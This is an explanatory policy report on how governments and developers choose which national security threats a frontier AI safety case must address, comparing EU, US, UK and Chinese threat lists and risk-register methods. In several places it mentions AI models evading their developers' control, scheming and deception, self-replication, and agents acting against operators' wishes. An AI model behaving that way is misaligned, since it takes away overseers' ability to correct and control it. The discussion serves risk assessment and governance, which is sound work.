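# Choosing which national security threats an AI safety case must address

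## What a safety case is and what its list of threats does

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The organisation that builds the system normally writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release the system. A reviewer then examines the case, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to make the decision. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Other industries where failures can kill, including aviation and defence, adopted them later. Since 2024, governments and AI companies have been trying to adapt the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them.

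A national security case is a safety case limited to the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Nobody can examine every way a general-purpose system might harm a country, so the case is based on a selected list of threats.

Safety cases began as a response to rule-based regulation, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport used to tell companies which design rules to follow. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that companies could follow the rules without examining their systems as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers treat a system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. There is little empirical evidence that this makes systems safer, though most practitioners think it does, and some critics think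 it creates false confidence.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the smallest claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: who can use the system, with what safeguards, and for how long before someone must write a new case.

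### An example from cybersecurity

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what one branch of such an argument could look like. Its top claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk. Beneath it are separate claims for different kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials) and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Alongside these is an easily overlooked claim that the breakdown is adequate, meaning that no major kind of danger is missing and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, and no test of the model can establish it. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on outside assessments to support it, including those of governments.

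One claim near the bottom of the cyber branch is that the system cannot help a technically minded person with no security training find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. In the template, "cannot help" means that even with the system's help, this person still performs below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Testers cannot have volunteers attack a real grid, so they use exercises instead. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the participant breaks into a practice system and proves it by retrieving a hidden string of characters. Testers give the challenges to some people with the AI system and others without it. If those with it do no better, the result supports the claim about infrastructure, provided that the exercises resemble real attacks, the volunteers resemble real attackers and the testers drew out everything the system can do. Goemans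 and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason why the evidence might fail to support a claim, and ask developers to write defeaters into the case. One of their examples is that evaluators under commercial pressure to release a system may pick tasks that it happens to do badly.

RAND, a policy research institute, has since run a test of this kind for the British government. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people, half of whom had AI models, to carry out three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The differences in completing a whole attack were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. A developer could have cited the trial as only modest support for the claim about novices. Novices with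 AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher on the easiest attack than novices without it, and a trial of this size can miss a real effect. Half of the participants with AI also had the model refuse to answer at times, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas the template's claim is about what a system can do without any.

The evidence also went out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent, running on models available in April 2026. With prompts that contained no real security knowledge, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. By December the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *Cyber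 Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do.

It does mean that the developer of such a model can no longer base its cyber case on the model being incapable of harm. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards hold, or that the model will behave well even though it is capable of harm. AISI anticipated this shift in 2024, when it wrote that capability tests were enough for the models of the day but that much stronger ones might need other kinds of argument. "Cyberattacks" stays on the list throughout, but the developer has to address it with a different argument.

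### The national security case and the incident rule

Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that safety cases also be used to define which events developers must report after release. Under this proposal, American law would require a developer to write a national security case before releasing a frontier system to the public. After release, any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and order changes, including changes to the case itself.

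Suppose a developer has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help a non-expert intercept communications within critical infrastructure. It then discovers that someone is using the system to coach them through such an attack on an electricity substation. The discovery undermines the claim, so the developer must report the discovery, whether or not the attack caused a power cut. Ortega modelled this requirement on other dangerous industries. In 2024, for instance, an American nuclear operator had to notify its regulator because a secondary containment building had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

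The rule is attractive because it is quick to apply. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms, and Ortega points out that a company's duty staff may not know whether misuse of their system could plausibly disable a water plant. Comparing an event with a written claim is easier, but it can still be hard because Ortega does not say how much an event must weaken a claim before the event counts.

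The proposal also doesn't settle which threats a case should cover. Ortega's examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A footnote adds mass persuasion and threats to the financial system from automated trading as plausible candidates, and leaves the choice to further research. Feakins and colleagues see the same gap in work on AI safety cases generally, and say the question of who decides which hazards count is pertinent for anyone who wants a regulator to evaluate safety cases. Their more basic complaint is that safety cases and security cases developed as separate disciplines, and that the phrase "national security safety case" would surprise a safety engineer. The complaint has some merit, because an attacker, unlike an accidental hazard such as a corroding pipe, can look for whatever the case leaves out.

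### What the list determines

Under Ortega's scheme, the list governs what the developer tests, what it builds safeguards against and what it must report. A developer may have to report an incident involving a threat it never tested for or built safeguards against, as in the hypothetical incident that closes Ortega's paper. An attacker uses an AI system to write deceptive emails, tailored to individual employees of an electricity grid, in the hope of bringing the grid down. The developer's case made the broad claim that the system's guardrails would resist manipulation and that the system therefore posed no cyber threat. The attack weakens that claim, so the developer reports the attack. But because the case had not foreseen this kind of email attack, the developer had neither measured the system's skill at it nor tried to limit that skill.

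If the list omits a threat, evidence of that threat does not weaken any claim in the case. For example, a developer whose case contains no claim about mass persuasion might find a foreign government using its system to run thousands of false personas before an election. The developer would have no test results to consult, no safeguard designed for the purpose and no duty under this rule to tell anyone.

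Developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible in a national security case, because every claim is a possible source of reportable incidents. Ortega acknowledges this problem and suggests that the agency that receives incident reports could also review each case before release and require certain high-level claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". A developer whose case never mentioned malware would then still have to report that its system had helped a novice write and spread some, because the incident would weaken the high-level claim. It would also weaken the developer's claim to have listed the relevant cyber dangers comprehensively.

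This works well within a field the agency has named, but it doesn't help with a field the agency has not thought of or has decided to leave out. Once an agency prescribes the high-level claims, developers will reasonably treat its list as complete, so in practice the agency becomes responsible for the claim that no major kind of danger is missing.

### Lists that are too short or too long

A short list of threats leaves dangers unexamined. For example, Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compared the case with the company's wider safety framework, which deals with misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). It found that the framework did not cover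 combinations of threats, such as a malicious user and a misaligned model together, or harm from plain mistakes or from many AI systems interacting. The case also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to choose a threshold themselves. They set it at losses above 1 billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. An accident that killed 300 people would meet that threshold but not the 1,000-death objective that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration.

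Covering more threats in a safety case takes much more work. The review of DeepMind's case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and it covered one kind of risk with no new testing of the model. At that rate, reviewing ten threats would take more than three person-years. Tests on people are slower than tests on models alone. For experiments on whether AI helps people with laboratory biology, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts the time for ethical approval, the experiments and the analysis at weeks to months. When RAND published its cyber trial in late May 2026, commercially available agents could already do what the trial's volunteers could not.

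A developer facing a long list of threats and a release date can delay the release or spread the same staff over more threats and support each claim less well. The second choice is likely to produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. This danger has grown because AI can now draft the document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a coherent safety case may therefore no longer show that anybody understood the system. A long list also leads to more reports. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of Ortega's proposal, compares the problem to that of a company's own security team, which misses attacks if it defines incidents too narrowly and is overwhelmed by needless work if it defines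 them too broadly.

Time pressure is increasing because developers have begun to discuss safety cases for decisions made before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

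### Terms for judging a threat

Choosing between candidate threats requires several separate judgements, which people don't distinguish when they talk about "risk" in everyday speech. A threat is a way people or an AI system could seriously harm a country, such as a cyberattack on its power grid. A scenario describes a threat as a chain of events, with an actor, a method, a target and a scale of harm. For example, a small criminal gang uses a model to find a flaw in a grid operator's software and blacks out a city for a week.

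Severity covers how much harm the scenario would do if it happened, how fast the harm would come, and whether anyone could reverse it. Likelihood is the probability that the scenario happens within a stated period. Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the two.

Marginal risk is the risk an AI model adds to what people could already do without it, which is why RAND needed a group of volunteers who had no AI. If the gang could have caused the blackout without the model, the blackout is just as severe, but the marginal risk is close to zero. Tractability is how much testing and safeguarding a model can reduce the threat with reasonable effort. A grave and likely threat may still be a poor candidate for a safety case if nothing the developer does to its model would make much difference. An official can place such a threat on a watch list of threats that the government studies and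 monitors but a safety case need not yet address.

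## Which threats governments now ask developers to address

Few governments require AI developers to write a document called a safety case. More require a safety framework, in which a developer explains in advance how it will test its models and what it will do if the results are worrying. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports signs of an emerging consensus on publishing such frameworks. A framework still needs a list of threats, and the lists governments had drawn up by the end of 2026 differ considerably.

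The lists also differ in legal force. The EU's list is in a voluntary code, but it stems from a binding law. California's list is law, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers voluntarily cooperate with the American federal government and Britain's AI Security Institute, and China's national framework is guidance.

### How the EU selects threats

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", its term for large-scale threats that come with advanced capabilities. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code's safety chapter over nine months, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025 as the *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a developer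 might sign because regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance some other way. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support when the Code came out, and Meta said it would not sign.

A signatory writes a general safety framework and then a report on each model, which it sends to the EU's AI Office before release. The report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Though not called a safety case, the report is close to one because it contains an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

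The Code requires every signatory to assess four specified threats and to search for others. The search starts from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples for developers to consider include major accidents, the concentration of power, and threats to critical infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes. Developers must also consult published research, records of incidents and near misses, experience with similar models, and any warnings from the AI Office.

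The developer then compares each candidate with a set of characteristics. Three are essential, and they come from the Act's own definition of systemic risk:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model.

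Six more characteristics contribute to the judgement:

- The risk grows as models become more capable, or appears only at the frontier.
- It grows as the model reaches more users.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Its effects are permanent or very hard to undo.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

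The Code does not assign weights to these six or say how many a risk must have.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose that hundreds of European ambulance services use dispatch software built on one model, and the developer is considering the risk that a faulty update makes the model misjudge emergency calls. This risk falls under public health and safety, and the Code includes major accidents among its examples. It also has most of the contributing characteristics. The danger grows with the number of services using the model, a single update could trigger it within minutes, hospitals could be overwhelmed, and deaths would be irreversible. The failure would also spread through every company that sells the software.

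It is hard to say whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A weaker model could also misjudge calls after a bad update, so the developer might conclude that the danger comes from widespread use and leave it off the list. An official could reply that ambulance services handed dispatch over to models only because the most advanced ones had become good enough to do it. Both readings are defensible, and the developer is the first to choose between them.

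If the developer puts the risk on its list, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified threats, it must define measurable capability levels in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other threat, it may use a different standard if capability levels don't suit the problem. The developer may release the model only if it judges all the risks acceptable, individually and together.

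The number of companies this affects depends on the definition of an advanced model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

### The four threats every signatory must assess

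**CBRN** threats include accidents as well as deliberate attacks. A model can contribute by making CBRN weapons accessible to less skilled people or by increasing the damage skilled people could do.

The drafters listed possible causes of **loss of control**, including deception, self-replication, and a model creating or improving other AI systems on its own.

**Cyber offence** means that a model enables sophisticated, large-scale attacks, including on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, the definition covers help to both novices and experts.

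**Harmful manipulation** is the use of a model to strategically distort beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It can be aimed at a large population or at a few people who make high-stakes decisions, so a campaign against a single finance minister could qualify.

The drafters wrote that they chose these four threats in light of the types of risk, the characteristics, the possible sources of risk and international approaches. They did not publish an assessment of each threat against each characteristic. An official outside the EU can borrow its criteria, but would have to work out why these four threats meet them and others do not.

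### What entered and left the EU list

The drafts show more of the reasoning than the final text does.

| Text | Threats every signatory must assess | Other threats |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Developers may identify more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers commit to considering more |
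| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Developers must search for more and assess any they identify |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed threats before it included criteria for choosing them. Its drafters asked readers which considerations should determine whether a risk is systemic and which risks to add. They received 354 survey responses on the draft.

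The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out criteria five weeks later. The drafters had considered the speed, reversibility and spread of the harm, along with three practical matters: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether model developers could meaningfully assess it, and whether earlier work had shown that at least parts of it could be assessed. The final list of characteristics has no equivalent of these practical tests, though the drafters still took international approaches into account when they specified the four threats. The final characteristics describe how bad a threat is and how closely it is tied to advanced AI, so an official who adopts them would need to judge separately whether a developer can do much about it.

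Automated AI research is no longer a separate item on the list. The second draft placed it under loss of human oversight, and the final definition of loss of control still includes models that create or improve AI systems autonomously.

The third draft of the Code of Practice moved discrimination to a group of optional risks, which the drafters thought were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They also read the Act as covering only risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, disputed both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Most of the Act's other duties apply to finished AI systems and not to the models inside them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million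 monthly users in the EU, so a company that makes a model but runs no such service is exempt.

This is a good objection to the drafters' first reason, because leaving a threat to another law makes sense only if that law binds someone able to reduce the threat. CDT's reply to their second reason is less conclusive. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also become more prejudiced against its speakers. This is evidence that discrimination can increase with capability, which is one of the contributing characteristics. It does not establish that discrimination is specific to the most advanced models, which the essential characteristic requires. CDT argues more broadly that the Act also recognises risks that grow with a model's reach, and that the drafters therefore interpreted it too narrowly.

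The duty to look for other threats was weakened during drafting and later restored. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* complained that the second draft did not make clear how "treating" some risks as systemic differed from "considering" others. The third draft made considering the others optional. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, objected that this optional category was "shockingly broad" because it included risks to critical infrastructure, privacy and democratic processes. The final text again requires developers to look for other threats, although they can still exclude any that are not specific to advanced capabilities.

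Financial instability has always been among the other threats. The first two drafts of the Code mentioned economic stability, the third named the stability of the financial system in its optional list, and the examples in the final version refer more generally to economic security. A developer following the Code therefore has reason to consider whether its model could destabilise markets, but does not have to assess that threat as it must assess manipulation.

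### The United States

The federal government concentrates on fewer threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025, the department gave the centre its present name and told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also examines foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence. A draft federal law released in June 2026 would give the centre a statutory basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

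President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It addresses a single threat, the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

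Developers in the scheme do not have to write a safety case or a public framework. The government does the assessment itself and does not disclose what level of capability concerns it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model.

State law covers more threats. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report on their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines catastrophic risk by a minimum level of harm and three ways in which a model could contribute to it:

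- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording about oversight narrows the cyber threat considerably. In Ortega's example, a person uses an AI system as a coach while attacking an electricity substation. The EU's definition of cyber offence could cover this if the attack were sophisticated and large enough. California's definition probably would not cover it, however much damage it did, because a human is directing the attack.

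New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. Three proposals were under discussion in early December:

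- **The FRONTIER Act.** As its sponsors introduced it in July, this bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The sponsors have since revised it.
- **The MONITOR Act.** Developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
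- **The SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with the power to block dangerous models, according to the news publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. It grew out of the June draft, which the head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI praised in ArcaMax for focusing on catastrophic risk and loss of control. If Congress keeps that focus, federal law will cover loss of control, which neither the executive order nor CAISI's 2025 instructions mention.

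### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute studies threats but does not tell developers which ones to address. The chairs of the EU's drafting group observed that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". It influences developers by testing models, often before release, and publishing methods they can use.

The institute's 2025 research agenda covers six kinds of danger. Its work on cyber misuse and on dual-use science, mainly chemistry and biology, overlaps with every other list. Its research on autonomous systems deals with loss of control, and its research on human influence with persuasion and manipulation. The other two areas are criminal misuse, such as fraud and child abuse, and societal resilience, which concerns the effects of widespread AI use. Ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and said it would not focus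 on bias or freedom of speech. They wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications.

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework covers a wide range of risks, from biased training data to changes in employment. These include cyberattacks, crime, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of public opinion, and AI that people can no longer control. The committee also thought AI errors in finance and other sectors could threaten economic stability. Because the list is so long, it gives developers little help in deciding which risks to focus on.

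In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) divide the dangers of AI into five areas: misuse and crime; the integrity of information; critical systems; social cognition and structural change; and catastrophic and existential risks. They consider the first three the most pressing because risks in these areas have already caused considerable harm. Researchers at Beijing institutions wrote most of the report for the World Internet Conference, and it does not represent official policy.

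More usefully, they match the response to the kind of harm. Frequent, fast-spreading harms call for quick containment, and slow changes in employment or education call for long-term monitoring. They reserve pre-release testing against preset capability thresholds for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. On this approach, a threat can be urgent without belonging in a safety case. Fraud, for instance, may need a rapid response from banks and police more than another test of the model.

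### Where the lists agree and differ

The table compares the lists that are in force or due to take effect in January 2027. It leaves out the three federal bills, whose texts are still changing.

| Threat | EU Code | US federal (CAISI and Executive Order 14409) | California and New York | UK institute | China's national framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Required | Biological and chemical named | Listed | Studied, mainly biological and chemical | Listed |
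| Cyberattacks | Required | Main focus | Listed if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Studied | Listed |
| Loss of control | Required | Not named | Listed | Studied | Listed |
| Manipulation | Required | Only foreign influence through foreign AI systems | Not listed | Studied | Listed |
| Discrimination | Example to consider | Not named | Not listed | Outside its focus | Listed |
| Financial instability | Example to consider, as economic security | Not named | Not listed | Not a named area | Mentioned as a sector risk |

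Cyberattacks and at least some CBRN threats appear in every column, and loss of control appears in all but the American federal one. This agreement is weaker evidence that these threats matter most than five independent judgements would be, because the drafters read one another's work. The EU experts had a legal duty to take international approaches into account, and New York's legislators adapted California's text.

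Governments disagree most clearly over manipulation, which every EU signatory must assess and the American states leave out. No government in the table requires developers to test specifically for financial instability, and only the EU and Chinese documents give them a reason to consider it.

Governments have published few reasons for their choice of threats. The EU drafters published criteria, and their third draft explained the optional risks. The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's instructions implies a preference for threats that testers can already measure, and British ministers cited security. These reasons support a general focus, but they would not help an official decide between two threats that are both measurable and relevant to security.

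Some exclusions depend on the cause of harm rather than its type. California's law does not count information that people could readily find elsewhere, which amounts to a rule about marginal risk. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Qiao and colleagues also leave out military use, though they call it an important part of AI safety governance.

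Despite these military exclusions, developers must still address some military threats. A developer in the EU, for example, must assess whether a foreign army could use its public model to attack a power grid. The exclusions cover harm from a government's own use of AI, such as a targeting system that misidentifies a school. A defence ministry may have separate procedures for that harm, but an official who copies one of these lists should check that such procedures exist.

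## Drawing up the candidates and writing each as a scenario

An official who does not want to adopt another government's list of threats has to draw up a longer one and then shorten it. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, written for departments that use AI, tells teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely they seem. If officials leave a threat off this first list, nobody will judge its severity or likelihood. They may be tempted to cut early because each threat on the final list takes months of work.

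### Where candidates come from

The obvious first step is to ask experts in government departments, universities and industry which threats to consider. But they may expect the next crisis to resemble one they have already studied. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that before Covid-19, British officials had based their worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. They have since broadened their approach to cover all five routes of disease transmission. Asking one department at a time also makes it easy to miss a threat that no single department covers.

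Intelligence agencies can add information about what hostile states and groups intend to do, much of which is secret. They are usually less help with accidents, and they tend to look only a short way ahead. The U.S. Intelligence Community's annual assessment, for example, covers threats "primarily during the next year" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). One exception is the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who in October 2025 raised the future risk of autonomous AI systems evading human control, according to the House of Lords Library.

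Politics may also influence what an assessment includes. The March 2026 American edition left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade. Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026) presents the omission as a sign that the Trump administration was shifting its focus. Nothing in that edition would have prompted an official using it as a checklist to consider election interference.

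Incident databases record what has already gone wrong. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents on five kinds of national security impact, and on how novel, imminent and autonomous the threat was. The novelty rating helps find incidents that don't fit anything already on the list. However, a public database can't include an incident that a company has kept to itself.

Governments may not hear of such incidents either. In March 2026, Britain's AI minister was asked how the AI Security Institute systematically learns of incidents in critical infrastructure. The minister's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described the institute's collaboration with developers and mentioned no reporting system. Even a reporting system can select the wrong events. Written evidence to the UK Parliament in 2026 objected to rules that measure an incident by its geographical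 spread and the number of users affected, because such rules miss new kinds of failure by autonomous systems. A small failure of a new kind can be more informative for finding candidates than a large, familiar one.

Taxonomies, such as the EU Code's five types of risk, can suggest threats that have not yet caused an incident. But people fill in one category at a time and miss combinations. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a 2025 assessment of 26 long-term pressures on the country, includes a workshop exercise that helps people find them. Participants pick several risks, at random if they like, and write short scenarios in which the risks interact. In one example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyberattacks more frequent and severe, and firms cannot hire enough people to defend themselves.

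A scenario about the next two years should reflect what models could do by the end of that period. Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 (*Artificial intelligence update*) that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate, models would complete tasks about 28 times as long after two years.

A trend in one skill doesn't show how people will use that skill, and the trend may change. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five possible futures, including "AI Disappoints" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI", instead of relying on a single forecast. A developer can draw candidate threats from futures this general but can't test a model against them.

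### How Britain identifies national risks

Britain has an established procedure for turning suggestions into a list of risks. Its classified National Security Risk Assessment covers the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. The latest edition of the public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials designed the procedure for emergency planning, so it will need adapting for AI safety cases.

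Each risk has an owner, normally the department with day-to-day responsibility for the subject. The owner assesses the risk's likelihood and impact, and expert panels with independent chairs review the assessment. This makes someone answerable for every entry, but it may also delay the assessment of a new threat until a department agrees to own it.

An older internal guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, explains how departments proposed risks. A department had to give its reasons and cite original sources. Its evidence might be new research, lessons from an exercise, or a change in an attacker's capability. A steering group from across government then considered three points:

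- whether the scenario had consequences that no existing entry covered
- whether it was much more likely than existing risks with similar consequences
- what adding it would mean for emergency planning

To qualify, a risk had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security. It also had to be capable of causing considerable harm. A department could show that the risk was likely enough with evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year, or with credible evidence that attackers had the intent and capability to carry out the attack and that Britain was vulnerable to it.

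The second option is useful for AI misuse, because few AI threats have a long enough history to yield a probability. It doesn't help with loss of control, where there may be no attacker's intent to assess. Officials could also exclude a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it. They marked excluded risks for future review, much like putting them on a watch list.

These rules predate the current register. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives no numerical threshold for inclusion and describes the entries as realistic possibilities that would have a national impact.

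New entries often follow real events. Officials added a cyberattack on water infrastructure after reported attacks on the sector, and a "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024. Defence Online (2026) counts seven additions in all, including interference in the democratic process, and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. Waiting for a precedent is a poor rule for an AI threat whose first occurrence could be catastrophic, though it is reasonable for hazards that recur on a modest scale.

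The rule against duplicates also needs changing. The register avoids several scenarios with similar consequences because emergency planners need much the same response to each. In a water outage, for example, they need much the same tankers whatever caused it. But a safety case has to deal with causes. If a gang uses a model to shut down a water company, or an AI agent does so against its operator's wishes, the same people lose their water, but the developer needs different tests and safeguards to prevent each event.

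The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from the 2023 register, has a rule that is easier to adapt. It adds scenarios for a risk if they would have substantially different impacts or "require significantly different planning". For a safety case, an official could replace "planning" with "testing or safeguards".

### Reasonable worst-case scenarios

British officials write each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The current pandemic scenario, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill. A plan based on a typical year would be of little use in such an emergency, and a plan for the worst imaginable event could cost unlimited money. Using the same standard for every risk also prevents officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another.

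Two departments could interpret "reasonable" differently, though the expert panels can reduce such inconsistencies. A more serious problem is that a single scenario can narrow preparations, as the influenza scenario did. In July 2025, the UK government (2025) promised to review how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. It was also preparing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to consider the country's capabilities to respond to a broader range of scenarios.

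With AI, what is plausible can change within months. For example, commercial AI agents had made RAND's cyber trial out of date before RAND published it. A scenario should therefore include a date and the models its author had in mind.

### AI as a chronic risk

The British government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are discrete events that require an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-running pressures that erode the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government also classes AI as a chronic risk.

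The government removed chronic risks from the national assessment in 2022 and now analyses them separately. It does not score them by probability and impact because it considers that approach less effective for such systemic and enduring problems.

Treating AI as a whole in this way is sensible. AI can make many different emergencies more likely or more harmful, so a single entry called "AI" would be too broad to be of much use. Instead, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks such as AI affect their scenarios. The department that owns a cyberattack scenario, for example, should explain how AI changes it.

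This arrangement has two drawbacks. AI has no score of its own, so officials cannot compare it directly with a pandemic or a power cut. An AI threat can also enter the register only as part of an acute event that someone has already written down. The 2025 analysis links AI to two acute risks, CBRN attacks and cyberattacks, but doesn't mention loss of control, which is neither.

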